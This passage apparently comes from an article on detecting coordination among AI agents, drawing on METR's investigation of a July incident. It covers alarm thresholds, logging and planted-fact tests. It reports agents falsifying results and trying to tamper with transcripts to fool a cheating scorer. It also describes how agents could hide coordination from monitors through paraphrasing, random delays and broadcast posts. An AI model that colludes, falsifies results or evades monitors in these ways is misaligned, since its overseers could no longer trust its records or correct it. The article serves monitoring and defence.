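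At p = 0.9%, the harm prevented has to be about 112 times the cost of responding. Saving an agent's logs or pausing it for a few minutes could easily meet that standard, but closing a platform would not. Operators could therefore set a low threshold for minor, reversible steps and a higher one for anything disruptive. Waiting until most agents have joined in would make the alarm more reliable, but on 11 July the alarm would have come after the attack had started.

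### What the logs must contain

Unusual traffic attracted attention before the July attack, but it didn't reveal the cause. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation. Two days later it moved to a fresh copy of the affected system, which erased an earlier message board that, according to Anderson, OpenAI had not detected. Agents were communicating again by 8 July.

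Judging whether agents coordinated requires a record of what each one read, what it did next and exactly when. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team reconstructed them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, which could easily make an effect appear to come before its cause.

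Incomplete logs can also hide coordination. METR's first sets of transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and METR was then very unsure how sophisticated the cooperation was. Gaps of that size would have lowered any measured reciprocity, as missing comments do on Moltbook. With the final set, METR could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them.

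Agents must not be able to alter the record. In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent had falsified results, though all the cases METR found were obvious, small-scale tests. Operators should therefore keep a second record on a system that the agents can't reach, and compare the two.

Outsiders rarely have any of this. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether copies of a model colluded, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing. A warning system has to be much cheaper, which is another reason to run simple measures on everything and closely read only what they flag.

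### Measures that agents could learn to satisfy

A measure can stop working once agents have a reason to influence it. Two agents can raise their reciprocity just by exchanging greetings. They can also keep cooperating while holding reciprocity at zero by addressing every post to everyone, hiding reuse by paraphrasing, and hiding synchrony with random delays.

The July agents are evidence that this is a practical concern. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and at least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts. METR found much less reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. The agents focused on the check they thought would affect their score. Developers should therefore avoid using a warning measure as a training reward, because training would favour any behaviour that keeps the measure low, including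 concealment.

Tests that change what agents can read are harder to satisfy than counts of what they write. An operator could give one randomly chosen agent a harmless invented fact that would be useful to others, then look for it in the actions of agents that should have had no access to it. If it turns up, information has passed between agents, regardless of how they worded it or whether any of them replied. Agents could learn to recognise planted facts, so operators would have to keep changing the facts.

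The choice of monitor also matters. METR relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that model. The team noticed no lies but couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was misleading. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch. Such monitors would also be less likely to respond to the same cause in the same way as the agents.
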